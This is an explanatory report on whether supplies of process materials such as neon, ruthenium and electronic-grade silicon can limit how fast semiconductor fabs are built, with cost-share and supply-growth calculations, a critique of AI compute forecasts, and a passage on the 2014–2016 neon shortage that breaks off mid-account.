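# Material supply limits on the rate of semiconductor fab construction

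## Chip factories and the materials they consume

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It needs a steady supply of process materials, which are the wafers, gases, chemicals and metals it uses up in making chips. These have to be extremely pure, and many come from a handful of producers. Since 2014, wars, export controls and lack of production capacity have cut the supply of several of these materials. Chipmakers are now expanding to meet demand for AI processors and memory, which raises the question of whether material supply can limit how fast the world adds chipmaking capacity.

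### Capacity, cost and construction time

Fabs carry out the front end of chipmaking. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on fab scheduling, describes this stage as a long sequence of interdependent steps on silicon wafers, distinct from the assembly and packaging that follow. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a month. Newer fabs use wafers 300 mm across, and many older ones use 200 mm. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so a count that mixes the two sizes is a poor measure of chip output.

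A leading-edge fab, one equipped for the smallest transistors in production, costs tens of billions of dollars. Morphy, in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, reports the consultancy IBS's estimate of $28 billion for a 2 nm fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month, or $560,000 for each monthly wafer start. IBS's figure for the previous generation, 3 nm, is $8 billion lower. (The nanometre labels name process generations and no longer correspond to any one dimension on the chip.) *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) gives a lower range, $15–20 billion, for a fab with EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, is spending $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan. That is about $22 billion each, between the two estimates.

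Construction times vary by region. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average times from ground-breaking to production, as listed by the market research firm TrendForce, were 682 days worldwide, 584 in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. Recent projects have taken longer. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* puts the time from the start of construction to volume production at 28 to 32 months in East Asia and 40 to 50 months in Europe, with some American fabs taking more than 50. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since a fab produces its first wafers well before it reaches volume production. McKinsey blames the American delays on permits and on construction crews with little experience of fabs.

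C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave an even longer schedule on an earnings call in April 2026. SemiWiki, an industry website, quotes him as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp up. Techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that Wei also said on the call that TSMC was converting machines from its 5 nm lines to make 3 nm chips. This partly avoids the wait, because it adds scarcer 3 nm capacity without a new building.

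### How fast capacity is growing

SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, tracks fabs line by line and publishes the standard forecasts. The third-quarter edition of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that total installed capacity will grow by 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects faster growth for the larger 300 mm wafers, at 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 through 2029. Capacity at the older 200 mm fabs will grow by 3% in 2026, to 7.9 million wafers a month, according to SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026).

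In June 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that leading-edge capacity, which it defines as 7 nm and below, would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14% a year. Capacity doubles in a little over five years at that rate, compared with twelve years at the overall rate of 6%. The 14% figure may well be too low now. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), TSMC said in April 2026 that it was doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity, with five 2 nm fabs starting to ramp up that year. Still, 6% overall and 14% at the leading edge are reasonable baselines for judging whether the supply of a material can keep up.

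Spending is rising much faster than capacity. According to SEMI figures in Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026), equipment purchases for 300 mm fabs rise 31% in 2026, to $149 billion, and construction spending rises 23%, to $47.5 billion. Some of this money pays for capacity that will only appear later, as SEMI expects 13 new 300 mm fabs or lines to start operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027. Some also pays for harder processes that add few wafers. This is clearest in memory, where SEMI (2026) expects makers to raise their spending on 300 mm equipment by 11% in 2027 while their capacity goes from 4.1 to 4.2 million wafers a month. SEMI attributes the slow growth in effective capacity to the move to more complex products. More complex wafers usually consume more materials.

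### A wafer's path through the fab

A wafer enters the fab as a polished slice of a single silicon crystal. It then goes through the same few kinds of steps repeatedly, gaining a patterned layer each time.

Deposition lays a thin film over the wafer's surface. In sputtering, a machine knocks atoms off a block of metal, called a target, and they settle on the wafer. Aluminium is a common target metal. In chemical vapour deposition, a gas reacts at the hot surface and leaves a solid. Tungsten hexafluoride, for example, leaves tungsten, which carries current between parts of the chip.

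In lithography, the fab marks out the pattern by coating the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and projecting patterned light onto it. A chemical developer then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed areas. Most lithography machines use deep ultraviolet lasers filled with a gas mixture that is mostly neon. EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, produce their light differently and use ultra-pure hydrogen.

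Etching removes the film wherever the photoresist does not cover it. Most etching uses gases containing fluorine or chlorine, which an electric field turns into a reactive plasma. Helium behind the wafer carries off the heat. Fabs also use liquid hydrofluoric acid to dissolve silicon oxide.

Cleaning the wafers between the other steps uses large volumes of hydrogen peroxide, acids, solvents and water. Nitrogen trifluoride strips residue from the inside of deposition chambers. Finally, polishing with a slurry, a liquid full of fine abrasive particles, flattens the wafer's surface for the next layer.

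How often this cycle repeats depends on the chip. McKinsey counts about 40 mask layers, each a separate round of patterning, for a 65 nm wafer and up to 110 for a 5 or 3 nm wafer. Material intensity, the amount of a material used per wafer, rises accordingly. McKinsey forecasts that US material consumption could grow by as much as 60% through 2030, while wafer starts grow by 45 to 47%. This implies up to 10% more material per wafer, averaged over all US fabs, old and new. A forecast based on wafer starts therefore slightly underestimates how much material the industry will need, and the gap may be larger at the leading edge.

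*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 industry account that put a wafer's time in the fab at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Each product has a fixed sequence of steps, called its recipe, and a wafer cannot skip a step when the gas for it runs out. A shortage of a material that makes up a tiny part of the fab's purchases can therefore stop wafers that have already gone through weeks of processing.

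### What a shortage can delay

New capacity requires a building, machines, and materials to run the machines. Any of these can be in short supply, and the effects depend on which one is.

A fab building needs ordinary inputs in unusual amounts. *No Permits, No Fabs*, the web summary of VerWey's study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists large plots of seismically quiet land, reliable water and electricity, skilled workers, transport, and room nearby for suppliers. If one of these is missing, the fab opens late. The machines come from a few specialised companies, and a late delivery leaves a finished cleanroom empty. Some ultra-pure material goes into the machines, such as the silicon that coats the mirrors in EUV machines, but the great majority of the material described in this section goes into wafers every day once the fab is running.

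A shortage of photoresist or neon lowers the output of existing fabs but does not physically delay the construction of new ones. It can still discourage a company from building if the company expects the shortage to last until its fab needs the materials. A fab started in mid-2026 would not need process materials in quantity until late 2028 in East Asia, or 2030 on a slow American schedule. A shortage today is therefore a poor reason to cancel a fab if a supplier can open a new plant within two years, but a more serious concern if new supply takes six.

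Material shortages worry fab builders largely because they can leave machines idle. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes roughly 35% of the levelized cost of chipmaking (the average cost of production over a fab's life) to equipment, another 10 to 15% to construction, and 25% to all materials combined. The owner bears most of the equipment and construction cost whether or not the fab runs, while any single gas or chemical is a small share of the total. A chipmaker therefore has good reason to pay several times the normal price for a gas it lacks, which gives suppliers good reason to find more. But higher prices only help if more can be supplied. McKinsey estimates that fabs and their suppliers typically need to use more than 75% of their capacity to be economical, so if a builder expected a lasting shortage to hold a new fab below that level, it would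 make sense to build a smaller one or wait.

Material suppliers may not be expanding as fast as fabs. McKinsey notes that investment in the United States and Europe has gone overwhelmingly to fabs, with only a fraction going to materials, so many of the new plants will rely on imports from Asia. This is mostly a problem of where materials are produced. Whether worldwide supply is sufficient is a separate question, and the answer varies by material.

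### Why purity makes a material scarce

The capacity to purify silicon and neon to electronic grade can run short. Chipmaking requires this grade, in which impurities often have to stay below one part per billion. The elements themselves will not run out, since silicon is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust and neon is in the air everywhere.

*Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chip industry now uses more than 85% of all non-radioactive elements. For as many of these as possible, the paper tries to find the highest purity that chipmakers ask for and the highest that any other industry does, using suppliers' catalogues, patents and government reports. It counts purity in nines, so 99.99% is 4N and 99.999% is 5N. Silicon has by far the largest gap between chipmaking and other uses. Germanium and gallium also have large gaps, while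 those for copper and neon are minor. The paper calls its purity figures a "best educated guess" and lacks a reliable pair of numbers for numerous elements, so its ranking is better read as a rough sorting than as a measurement.

Their case studies are more informative because they show how the extra nines are achieved. Furnaces turn quartz into silicon metal that is 98 to 99% pure. A chemical process in a Siemens reactor then refines the metal into polysilicon at 9N. Growing a single crystal from the melt, by the Czochralski process, brings it to 11N or better, about one foreign atom in a hundred billion. Each stage is a separate industry with its own plants. Quartz is abundant, and only about 1% of the amount extracted in 2019 went to electronics, but Roussilhe and colleagues count just 35 factories worldwide that can make single-crystal wafers. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO,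 hold more than half of that production.

Gold, by contrast, is rare but relatively easy to obtain at the purity electronics needs. Ore contains about 3.5 grams per tonne, and electronics accounted for 271 of the 4,550 tonnes bought worldwide in 2023. Bullion already has to be 4N, and the same electrolysis that produces it can reach the 5N that electronics generally requires, so a chipmaker who needs more gold can draw on refineries that serve jewellers and banks. Aluminium is an intermediate case. The commercial metal is about 2N, and refining it to 5N takes two further stages, in a market where five companies hold a 79% share.

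The useful things to know about a material are how many extra industrial steps it takes to turn the ordinary grade into the electronic grade, and how many plants perform those steps. As the chip industry grows, chipmakers have to persuade someone to build more of these plants.

A new materials plant does not relieve a shortage as soon as it opens, because a fab tests material from any new supplier or plant before accepting it. This testing, called qualification, is reasonable because a contaminant at a few parts per billion may do no visible harm until the finished chips fail their tests, and by then it may have ruined every wafer in the line. If a fab wants to see finished chips before it switches, a single trial takes a full production cycle, which is 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced process.

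Purity cannot be the whole explanation, because neon has a small purity gap and chipmakers still faced neon shocks in 2014 and 2022. Neon supply is vulnerable because of how the gas is produced. It comes from air separation units, large plants that liquefy air and split it into its components, mainly to sell oxygen and nitrogen. Recovering neon is profitable only if the plant makes at least 800 tonnes of oxygen a day, according to a source that Roussilhe and colleagues cite, and plants of that size generally stand beside steelworks, whose blast furnaces consume the oxygen. In 2017, about 40 plants worldwide could produce the crude mixture of neon and helium, and 18 could purify it.

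Neon is a by-product, so its supply depends on how much of something else a producer makes. If the price of neon rises, owners of existing oxygen plants may add recovery equipment, which most plants still lack, but steelmakers will not build more blast furnaces. The same constraint applies to helium, most of which comes from natural gas, and gallium, which refiners extract while turning bauxite into alumina. Supply of all three can grow quickly until producers recover all the material available at the main industry's current output. After that, it can grow only as fast as that industry does.

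## How a limit on growth is calculated from material supply

### Price and absence

A shortage reaches a chipmaker either as a higher price or as a missing delivery. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain, explains why the higher price rarely does much harm. The explanation rests on cost share, the fraction of a product's cost that goes on one input. If a wafer costs C to process, and the fab uses a quantity x of some gas at price p, the gas has a cost share of

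θ = px / C

Suppose the price rises by a small amount Δp and the fab goes on using the same quantity. The wafer's cost goes up by xΔp. As a fraction of the original cost that is xΔp / C, which equals (px / C) × (Δp / p). In words:

percentage rise in cost = θ × percentage rise in price

The fab might respond to a price rise by changing its recipe to use less of the gas. For a small rise this makes almost no difference, since a fab that already uses the cheapest recipe has little to gain by changing it. For a large rise the change may reduce the added cost, so the formula gives the maximum cost increase.

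If the price of a hypothetical gas that makes up 0.1% of a wafer's cost rises to ten times its original level, the wafer costs 0.9% more. But McKinsey puts all materials together at 25% of the total cost, so doubling the price of every material would make chips cost 25% more.

Akimitsu argues that as an input's share of cost approaches zero, its price stops mattering and only the available quantity matters. Without the gas, the fab cannot make the wafer at any price.

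High prices and unavailability are less separate than this suggests, though. In an open market, a chipmaker willing to pay ten times the normal price can usually outbid other buyers for the gas. For the gas to be truly unavailable, something else has to go wrong, such as a government forbidding the sale, or chipmakers already buying nearly all the electronic-grade supply, so that they can only outbid each other.

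### What a concentration index can and cannot show

Akimitsu measures how concentrated the supply of each input is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies also use. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

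For minerals, Akimitsu uses countries' shares instead of companies'. Silicon metal scores 7,590 because China makes 87% of it, and tungsten scores 6,242 because China makes 79%. Where the data group small producers together, the calculation leaves out their squared shares, so the scores are, if anything, slightly low.

The index is a reasonable guide to who could cut off a supply, but a poor one to how fast that supply can grow, because it ignores stocks, spare capacity and construction times. A material with a single supplier whose plant is half idle scores 10,000, yet its output could double at short notice. A material with ten equal suppliers all running at full capacity scores only 1,000, but customers cannot get another kilogram until somebody builds a plant. Country scores also leave out competition between firms within a country. Akimitsu accepts part of this criticism, noting that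 a large share need not bring power over prices where new firms can enter easily or the buyer is powerful.

Comparing the index across stages of production is more informative. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu finds that mining is more concentrated than reserves, and that refining is more concentrated still wherever data exist. Graphite, for example, scores 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Most of the concentration therefore comes from where companies and governments chose to build plants. Others can in principle build elsewhere, but this takes time. A higher price immediately makes more ore worth mining, but Akimitsu cites International Energy Agency estimates that construction alone takes four to five years at a known deposit.

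### From tonnes to wafers

The most wafers that a material can support in a year is

maximum wafers = (total supply − other users' demand) / (material per wafer × fraction not recycled)

Total supply is the supply at the stage with the least capacity. If purifiers can process only half of the world's crude output to electronic grade, total supply is that half. The recycled fraction is the share of the material that the fab, or a refiner working for it, recovers and reuses. Including recovered material in total supply and also subtracting it in the denominator would count it twice.

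How fast the supply available to fabs can grow depends heavily on the share they already use. In a hypothetical example, world supply starts at 100 units and grows 5% a year, reaching 127.6 after five years. Fabs start with 20 units and other users take 80. If the other users' demand stays flat, fabs can have 47.6 units in the fifth year, which is growth of 19% a year. If fabs had started with 80 units and other users had stayed at 20, fabs could have 107.6 units, which is growth of only 6% a year.

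The reason is that fabs receive the whole increase in both cases, and five extra units are a quarter of 20 but only a sixteenth of 80. In general, if fabs take a share s of a supply that grows at rate g, and other users grow at rate h, fabs' supply in the first year can grow at

(g − (1 − s)h) / s

The advantage of being a small user shrinks as the user's share of the supply grows. Fabs that start with 20 units can grow by 25% in the first year but only 15% in the fifth, when they take more than a third of the supply.

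The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The table gives the average growth rate over five years, again with invented numbers and with total supply growing 5% a year throughout.

| Assumption | Fabs start with 20 of 100 | Fabs start with 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' demand stays flat | 19% | 6% |
| Other users grow 5% a year | 5% | 5% |
| Other users grow 7% a year | −5% | 4% |
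| Other users flat, recycling rises from zero to half | 37% | 22% |
| Other users grow 5%, recycling rises from zero to half | 21% | 21% |
| Fabs outbid every other user | 45% | 10% |

If other users' demand grows as fast as supply, fabs also grow at 5%, whatever their share. If that demand grows slightly faster than supply, a small share becomes a disadvantage. If it grows 7% a year, the increase exceeds the whole increase in supply, and fabs that began with 20 units end with 15.

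Recycling more of a material gives a large but one-time increase in the number of wafers that a given supply can support. Going from no recycling to recycling half the material doubles that number. Spread over five years, the doubling allows wafer output to grow 15% a year, but it adds no further growth after that. To double the number again, fabs would have to recover three quarters of the material.

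The limit on growth is lower if each wafer needs more material. If other users' consumption of the material grows by 5% a year and each wafer needs 10% more of it by the fifth year, the number of wafers can grow by only 3% a year, half the 6% baseline for growth in total fab capacity.

The least certain term in the formula is usually other users' demand. The formula subtracts it from supply as a fixed amount, but in practice buyers compete for the material. Fabs can often pay more than other users, and the bottom row of the table shows the extreme case in which they take the whole supply. Whether they can get near that depends on who the other users are, since a maker of party balloons will give up helium sooner than a hospital with an MRI scanner.

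### A by-product metal: ruthenium

Ruthenium, a metal related to platinum, is a useful test case because its supply is fairly well documented. Chipmakers use it in very thin films. For example, Applied Materials, which makes deposition machines, sells a process that lines copper wiring with 2 nm of ruthenium and cobalt, and began shipping it for the 3 nm generation. Later chips may need more ruthenium. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec showcases scalable 16nm Ru interconnects* (2025) describes wires made of ruthenium, which the Belgian research centre imec is developing for the lowest layer of wiring in the A7 generation, several generations after 2 nm.

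The International Platinum Group Metals Association's *PGM Fact Sheet Ruthenium* (2026) puts refined ruthenium output at 31 tonnes in 2025, about 3 tonnes more than in 2019, or growth of 1.7% a year. More than 90% comes from South Africa. Ruthenium is a by-product that makes up only 7% of mined platinum-group metal, so nobody opens a mine just to produce it. If platinum prices justified more mining, restarting an old mine would take 8 to 18 months, a shallow new one three to four years, and a deep shaft six to eight years.

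We assume each wafer uses half a gram of ruthenium before recycling, which is deliberately high. A solid ruthenium film 50 nm thick over a whole 300 mm wafer weighs 0.044 grams, so half a gram allows for a process that leaves less than a tenth of the metal on the wafer. Such low yields are realistic. According to *Ruthenium Circularity for the Semiconductor Industry*, by Heraeus, which sells ruthenium recovery services, only a small fraction of the ruthenium used in deposition ends up on the chip, and most of it goes into a waste stream from which a refiner can recover it.

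If output keeps growing at its recent pace, mines will supply about 1.6 tonnes more ruthenium in 2028 than in 2025. If fabs got all of that increase and used half a gram per wafer, enough for a thick layer, it would cover 3.2 million wafers a year without recycling, or 16 million if refiners return 80% of the metal. SEMI's forecast for capacity at 7 nm and below in 2028 is equivalent to 16.8 million wafers a year. If all those wafers needed a thick layer, supply would be far too small without recycling and just about adequate with it. If each needed only a 2 nm film, with the same share of metal wasted in deposition, the extra 1.6 tonnes would cover 80 million wafers without recycling. The thin film is much closer to what fabs use today. The assumed thickness changes the result 25-fold, far more than any plausible error in the mining figures.

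Existing users already want more ruthenium than the mines produce, so the extra metal would not automatically go to fabs. Mining Weekly's *Ruthenium prices hit record high as AI boom squeezes supply* (2026) quotes a forecast by the consultancy Metals Focus of a 203,000-ounce (6.3-tonne) deficit in 2026, equal to a fifth of a year's output. Fabs could still buy from existing stocks or outbid other users, although the formula, taken literally, leaves them with nothing when there is a deficit. The price rose from $560 an ounce to about $1,750 in the year to March 2026.

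The higher price of ruthenium would barely affect a chipmaker's costs. Even if each wafer used half a gram, the increase would add $19 per wafer. IBS's estimate of the cost of building a 2 nm fab, spread over five years, comes to about $9,300 per wafer. The extra $19 is 0.2% of that, and a smaller share of the full cost of making the wafer.

Other users have more reason to cut back. Johnson Matthey (2026), a refiner of these metals, forecasts that total ruthenium demand will fall by 6% in 2026, because lower consumption by the chemical industry will outweigh a five-year high in use for hard disks. Johnson Matthey does not attribute the fall to price, and Asian chemical producers had other troubles that year, including a shortage of petrochemicals. But the International Platinum Group Metals Association notes that chemical companies can switch to other catalysts in some processes if they accept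 lower performance. Hard disk makers are harder for chipmakers to compete with, because data centres need disks as well as chips. The AI boom therefore raises both industries' need for ruthenium, at least until newer disk designs that use less of the metal take over.

### Comparing required growth with past growth

The ruthenium example only extended a recent trend, which is a weak way to judge what producers could do if demand rose sharply. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (Kavlak, McNerney and colleagues, 2015) instead calculated how fast a metal's output would have to grow, then checked whether any metal's output had ever grown that fast for that long.

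Their subject was solar panels. For each metal they estimated the output needed in 2030 as

solar installations in 2030 × metal per gigawatt + other uses in 2012 × (1 + n)¹⁸

Here n is the metal's own median growth rate in the past, and 18 is the number of years from 2012 to 2030. They derived the metal per gigawatt from the thickness and density of the panel's active layer, the panel's efficiency and the losses in manufacturing. The required growth rate r is then the one that satisfies

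output needed in 2030 = output in 2012 × (1 + r)¹⁸

The comparison uses US Geological Survey data on 32 metals from 1972 to 2012, with a constant growth rate fitted to every 18-year period. The median rate was 2.3% a year. Only 5% of the rates were above 9%, a rate that multiplies output almost fivefold over 18 years, and the highest was 14.7%.

The table shows Kavlak and colleagues' results for a scenario in which the world installs 275 gigawatts of solar panels in 2030 and gets 8% of its electricity from the sun. Each row gives the result if all the panels are of a single type. The last column is their estimate of how much of each by-product metal could be recovered, with perfect efficiency, from the ore that the main industry was processing in about 2012.

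| Metal | Type of panel | Output in 2012 (tonnes) | Needed in 2030 (tonnes) | Growth needed per year | Recoverable (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellurium | Cadmium telluride | 500 | 20,760 | 23% | 1,430 |
| Indium | CIGS | 780 | 8,250 | 14% | 1,350 |
| Selenium | CIGS | 2,240 | 14,660 | 11% | 5,500 |
| Gallium | CIGS | 380 | 2,490 | 11% | 12,500 |
| Cadmium | Cadmium telluride | 20,900 | 42,340 | 4% | 40,500 |
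| Silicon | Crystalline silicon | 7.8 million | 12.2 million | 2.5% | Not a by-product |

(CIGS panels use a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium.)

Tellurium failed both tests. Its production would have to grow 23% a year, which no metal in the data had ever sustained, and the ore mined for copper did not contain nearly enough tellurium. Even at the record growth rate of 14.7%, tellurium supply would limit cadmium telluride panels to 80 gigawatts a year in 2030. Gallium would also need unusually fast growth, but the bauxite already being mined contained five times as much gallium as the scenario required. Panels used a tiny fraction of silicon output, so even if they supplied all the world's electricity in 2030, silicon output would not have to grow faster than other metals had in the past. The same was true when Kavlak and colleagues looked only at metallurgical-grade silicon,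 the purer form from which almost all solar silicon comes. They did not test whether the plants that refine it further could expand as quickly.

Solar power has since grown much faster than in the scenario, which has 1,850 gigawatts of panels in place by 2030. The world passed that total in 2024, and nearly all of the installed panels are crystalline silicon. This fits the finding that silicon had room to grow, but it provides little evidence about whether tellurium would have run short, because cadmium telluride panels never came close to supplying the whole market. When one technology needs a scarce metal and a rival does not, a material limit can lower the first technology's market share while the total keeps growing. Chipmakers have fewer alternatives, since a fab cannot easily swap one gas for another within a fixed recipe.

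Recent gallium output provides a rough check on the historical growth rates. Akimitsu gives world output of 909 tonnes in 2025, which implies growth of about 7% a year since 2012, if the two figures cover the same grades. That is close to gallium's earlier median of 6.8% and well below the 11% in the scenario. But CIGS panels were never widely adopted, so demand never required producers to grow by 11% a year.

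The main weakness of this method is that past growth rates depend on what customers wanted to buy as well as what producers could supply. For most metals in most decades, customers probably wanted less than producers could have supplied. A required rate within the historical range is therefore good evidence that producers can meet it, but a rate above that range is only unprecedented, not necessarily impossible.

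The same method works for chips if it accounts for the fabs' share of demand. Suppose leading-edge fabs grow at 14% a year for four years, roughly the rate in SEMI's forecast, while all other demand stays flat. If those fabs initially use a fifth of a material's output, total output has to grow by 3.3% a year, not far above the median for metals. If they initially use four fifths, it has to grow by 11.6% a year, which few metals have sustained. This comparison is probably too strict, because the growth rates for metals cover 18 years, and output can grow faster over four years than over 18. A fab build-out should be compared with four-year growth rates, which would include many more extreme values.

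### The weakest link in AI forecasts

Forecasters of AI computing power use a related method. They estimate how much computing each input would allow and treat the lowest estimate as the limit. Epoch AI, a research institute, did this in 2024 to see whether the computing used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It looked at electricity, chips, training data and latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a huge cluster of processors.

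Epoch AI's central estimate was that chip supply would permit a training run of 9×10²⁹ arithmetic operations, with a range of 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰. Electricity supply would permit between 2×10²⁸ and 2×10³⁰ if developers spread the run over several sites. The ranges for data and latency extended higher. Epoch AI thought a run of about 2×10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the first limit and chips the second.

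Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's leading AI processor would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity in 2024. Production of AI processors could therefore grow by 30 to 100% a year while leading-edge wafer output grew by 5 to 20%. Epoch AI expected two tighter constraints than wafer supply: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one module, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor.

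The fabs' share matters so much in the wafer formula because the supply to one use can grow much faster than the total, as with electricity. Epoch AI projected that the power capacity of American data centres would grow by 15% a year, from about 40 gigawatts to 90 in 2030. It expected the power used by non-AI computing to grow by 8% a year, from 37 gigawatts to about 60. That would leave about 30 gigawatts for AI, up from 3. AI's power supply could therefore grow by about 47% a year, three times as fast as the total.

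An online calculator for a Stanford course shows what happens without this step. Its default growth rates, drawn mostly from Epoch AI's research, are 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for network connections and 15% for energy. Energy has the lowest rate, so the calculator gives 15% as the growth rate of AI computing. The page describes the 15% as power for AI data centres, but in Epoch AI's study it was the rate for all data centres, most of which did other work. If the calculator used 47% instead, energy would no longer be the lowest of the four.

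The comparison has two further problems. First, the calculator measures chip production in computing power but energy in electricity, and processors do more with each watt every year. Epoch AI put that improvement at 28% a year. With 47% more power each year as well, computing could grow by 88% a year, about twice the rate for chips. Second, memory bandwidth measures the speed of each new generation of hardware, so its growth rate does not directly affect how many chips the world can make. The page is labelled a "pedagogical toy" and includes a warning that it treats connected inputs as independent. These simplifications are fair for teaching but would make a forecast badly wrong.

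When the world's output of a gas grows by 3% a year, fab growth is limited to 3% only if fabs already use all the gas or other users' consumption also grows by 3%. Even then, fabs can grow faster if they recycle more of the gas or use less of it per wafer.

Spare capacity can also delay a limit for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has enough machines to make 100 wafers and enough of a gas to make 200, and that machine capacity grows by 10% a year and gas supply by 2%. Although the gas supply grows more slowly, it will not limit production for about nine years. Which input runs out first depends on the starting quantities as well as the growth rates.

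### When a limit binds

A calculation can show that a material might limit chip output or delay fabs, but showing that it did requires evidence. A shortage can leave three kinds of evidence: higher prices, rationing, and lost output or delayed openings. Only lost output and delayed openings show that the limit was binding, meaning that more of this material would have led to more chips or an earlier fab, while more of anything else would not.

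A price rise means that buyers want more of a material than sellers offer at the old price. The rise may simply move the material from other users to fabs, without reducing chip output. Ruthenium tripled in price, but that alone is not evidence that fabs made fewer wafers. Speculators can also add to a rise, and an analyst quoted in Mining Weekly thought that investors had probably done so with ruthenium.

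Rationing is more serious because paying more no longer secures supply. Suppliers may deliver only part of what a customer ordered, or a government may release a material one licence at a time. If the material can be stored for long enough, a fab with stocks can keep running for some time. For example, if the fab holds six months' use of a chemical and deliveries fall by a quarter, the stock lasts for 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months. If deliveries stop altogether, it lasts for six months. The fab loses no output if a new supplier qualifies within that time, and it can make the stock last longer by recycling the chemical or changing the process to use less of it.

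Lost output means that a fab started fewer wafers than its machines and orders allowed because it lacked the material. A delayed opening means that the building and machines were ready and customers were waiting, but the owner did not open the fab for lack of the material. Both definitions require that machines and customers were available, because shortages of several things often come at once and chip demand can fall during a shortage. For example, a fab that cuts production during a gas shortage may be doing so because it lacks orders.

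Even a loss of output does not necessarily limit growth for long. A fab that stops for a month because it has no gas loses a month of wafers, but its owner can still open the next fab on time. A shortage slows the growth of world capacity only if it outlasts stockpiles and then either continues for as long as it takes to build and qualify new supply or recurs whenever fabs expand.

Lost growth is hardest to detect when a company that expects a shortage shrinks or cancels a planned fab, because there are no idle machines to count. Outsiders can identify this loss only if the company explains why it changed the plan. Companies have reasons to be vague, since naming a scarce material would invite its supplier to raise the price.

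## Neon: the Ukrainian supply shocks of 2014 and 2022

Neon has run short twice since 2014, both times partly because of war in Ukraine, where a few companies purified half or more of the neon that chipmakers used. Prices rose severalfold each time, but there is no documented case of a fab cutting output for lack of neon. The first shortage ended when laser makers found ways to use much less of the gas and new plants opened in China. In the second, fabs relied on stocks and other suppliers for the first months, and then demand for chips fell.

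### What neon does in the laser

Deep ultraviolet lithography machines get their light from excimer lasers. An electric discharge in a chamber of gas briefly joins argon or krypton atoms to fluorine, and the resulting molecules give off ultraviolet light as they fall apart. Neon makes up about 96% of the gas, according to *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, by Cacouris and Rausa of the laser maker Cymer. The molecules form in collisions between three particles, which neon promotes without reacting with the fluorine. Helium could in principle replace neon, but it makes the laser much less efficient.

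The laser does not use up the neon. By-products of the discharge build up in the chamber, so the control system regularly injects a little fresh gas and occasionally replaces all of the gas. Before the first shortage, fabs generally discarded the old gas, although it was still more than 95% neon. A fab's neon consumption therefore depended mostly on how often its lasers refreshed their gas, which software largely controlled.

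### How Ukraine came to dominate purification

Neon makes up 0.0018% of air. Air separation plants beside steelworks draw it off in a crude mixture with nitrogen and helium. This mixture is about half neon, according to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). A separate plant purifies the neon to at least 99.999% for use in lasers. A specialty gas company then adds fluorine and either argon or krypton.

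The Soviet Union equipped all the oxygen plants at its steelworks to capture neon, krypton and xenon. Fukuda, of the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton, traces the large neon capacity partly to Soviet work on laser weapons. Between 1990 and 2012, many of these plants released their crude neon into the air because nobody would buy it.

Ukrainian companies learned to purify neon to laser grade, and some of their crude neon came from Russian steelworks. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a staff briefing from the US International Trade Commission, estimates that Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014 and about half of the world's neon in 2022. Other estimates for 2022 range from 40% to 70%. The United States imported nearly all its semiconductor-grade neon from Ukraine. South Korea depended on Ukraine far less, buying 23% of its imported neon there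 in 2021 and 60% from China, according to the Korean journalist Son.

### The first shortage, 2014 to 2016

The fighting that began in Ukraine in 2014 only partly caused the neon shortage. Fukuda explains that steelmakers in Eastern Europe were also closing old oxygen plants or replacing them with new ones that did not recover neon. The world lost about 125 million litres of annual neon production between 2012 and 2014. In 2015 it produced 400 million litres, about 75 million (16%) less than buyers wanted. Cacouris and Rausa similarly report that chipmakers expected their deliveries to fall by at least 15%. Gas suppliers in Japan forecast that they would run out of neon by the end of August 2015.

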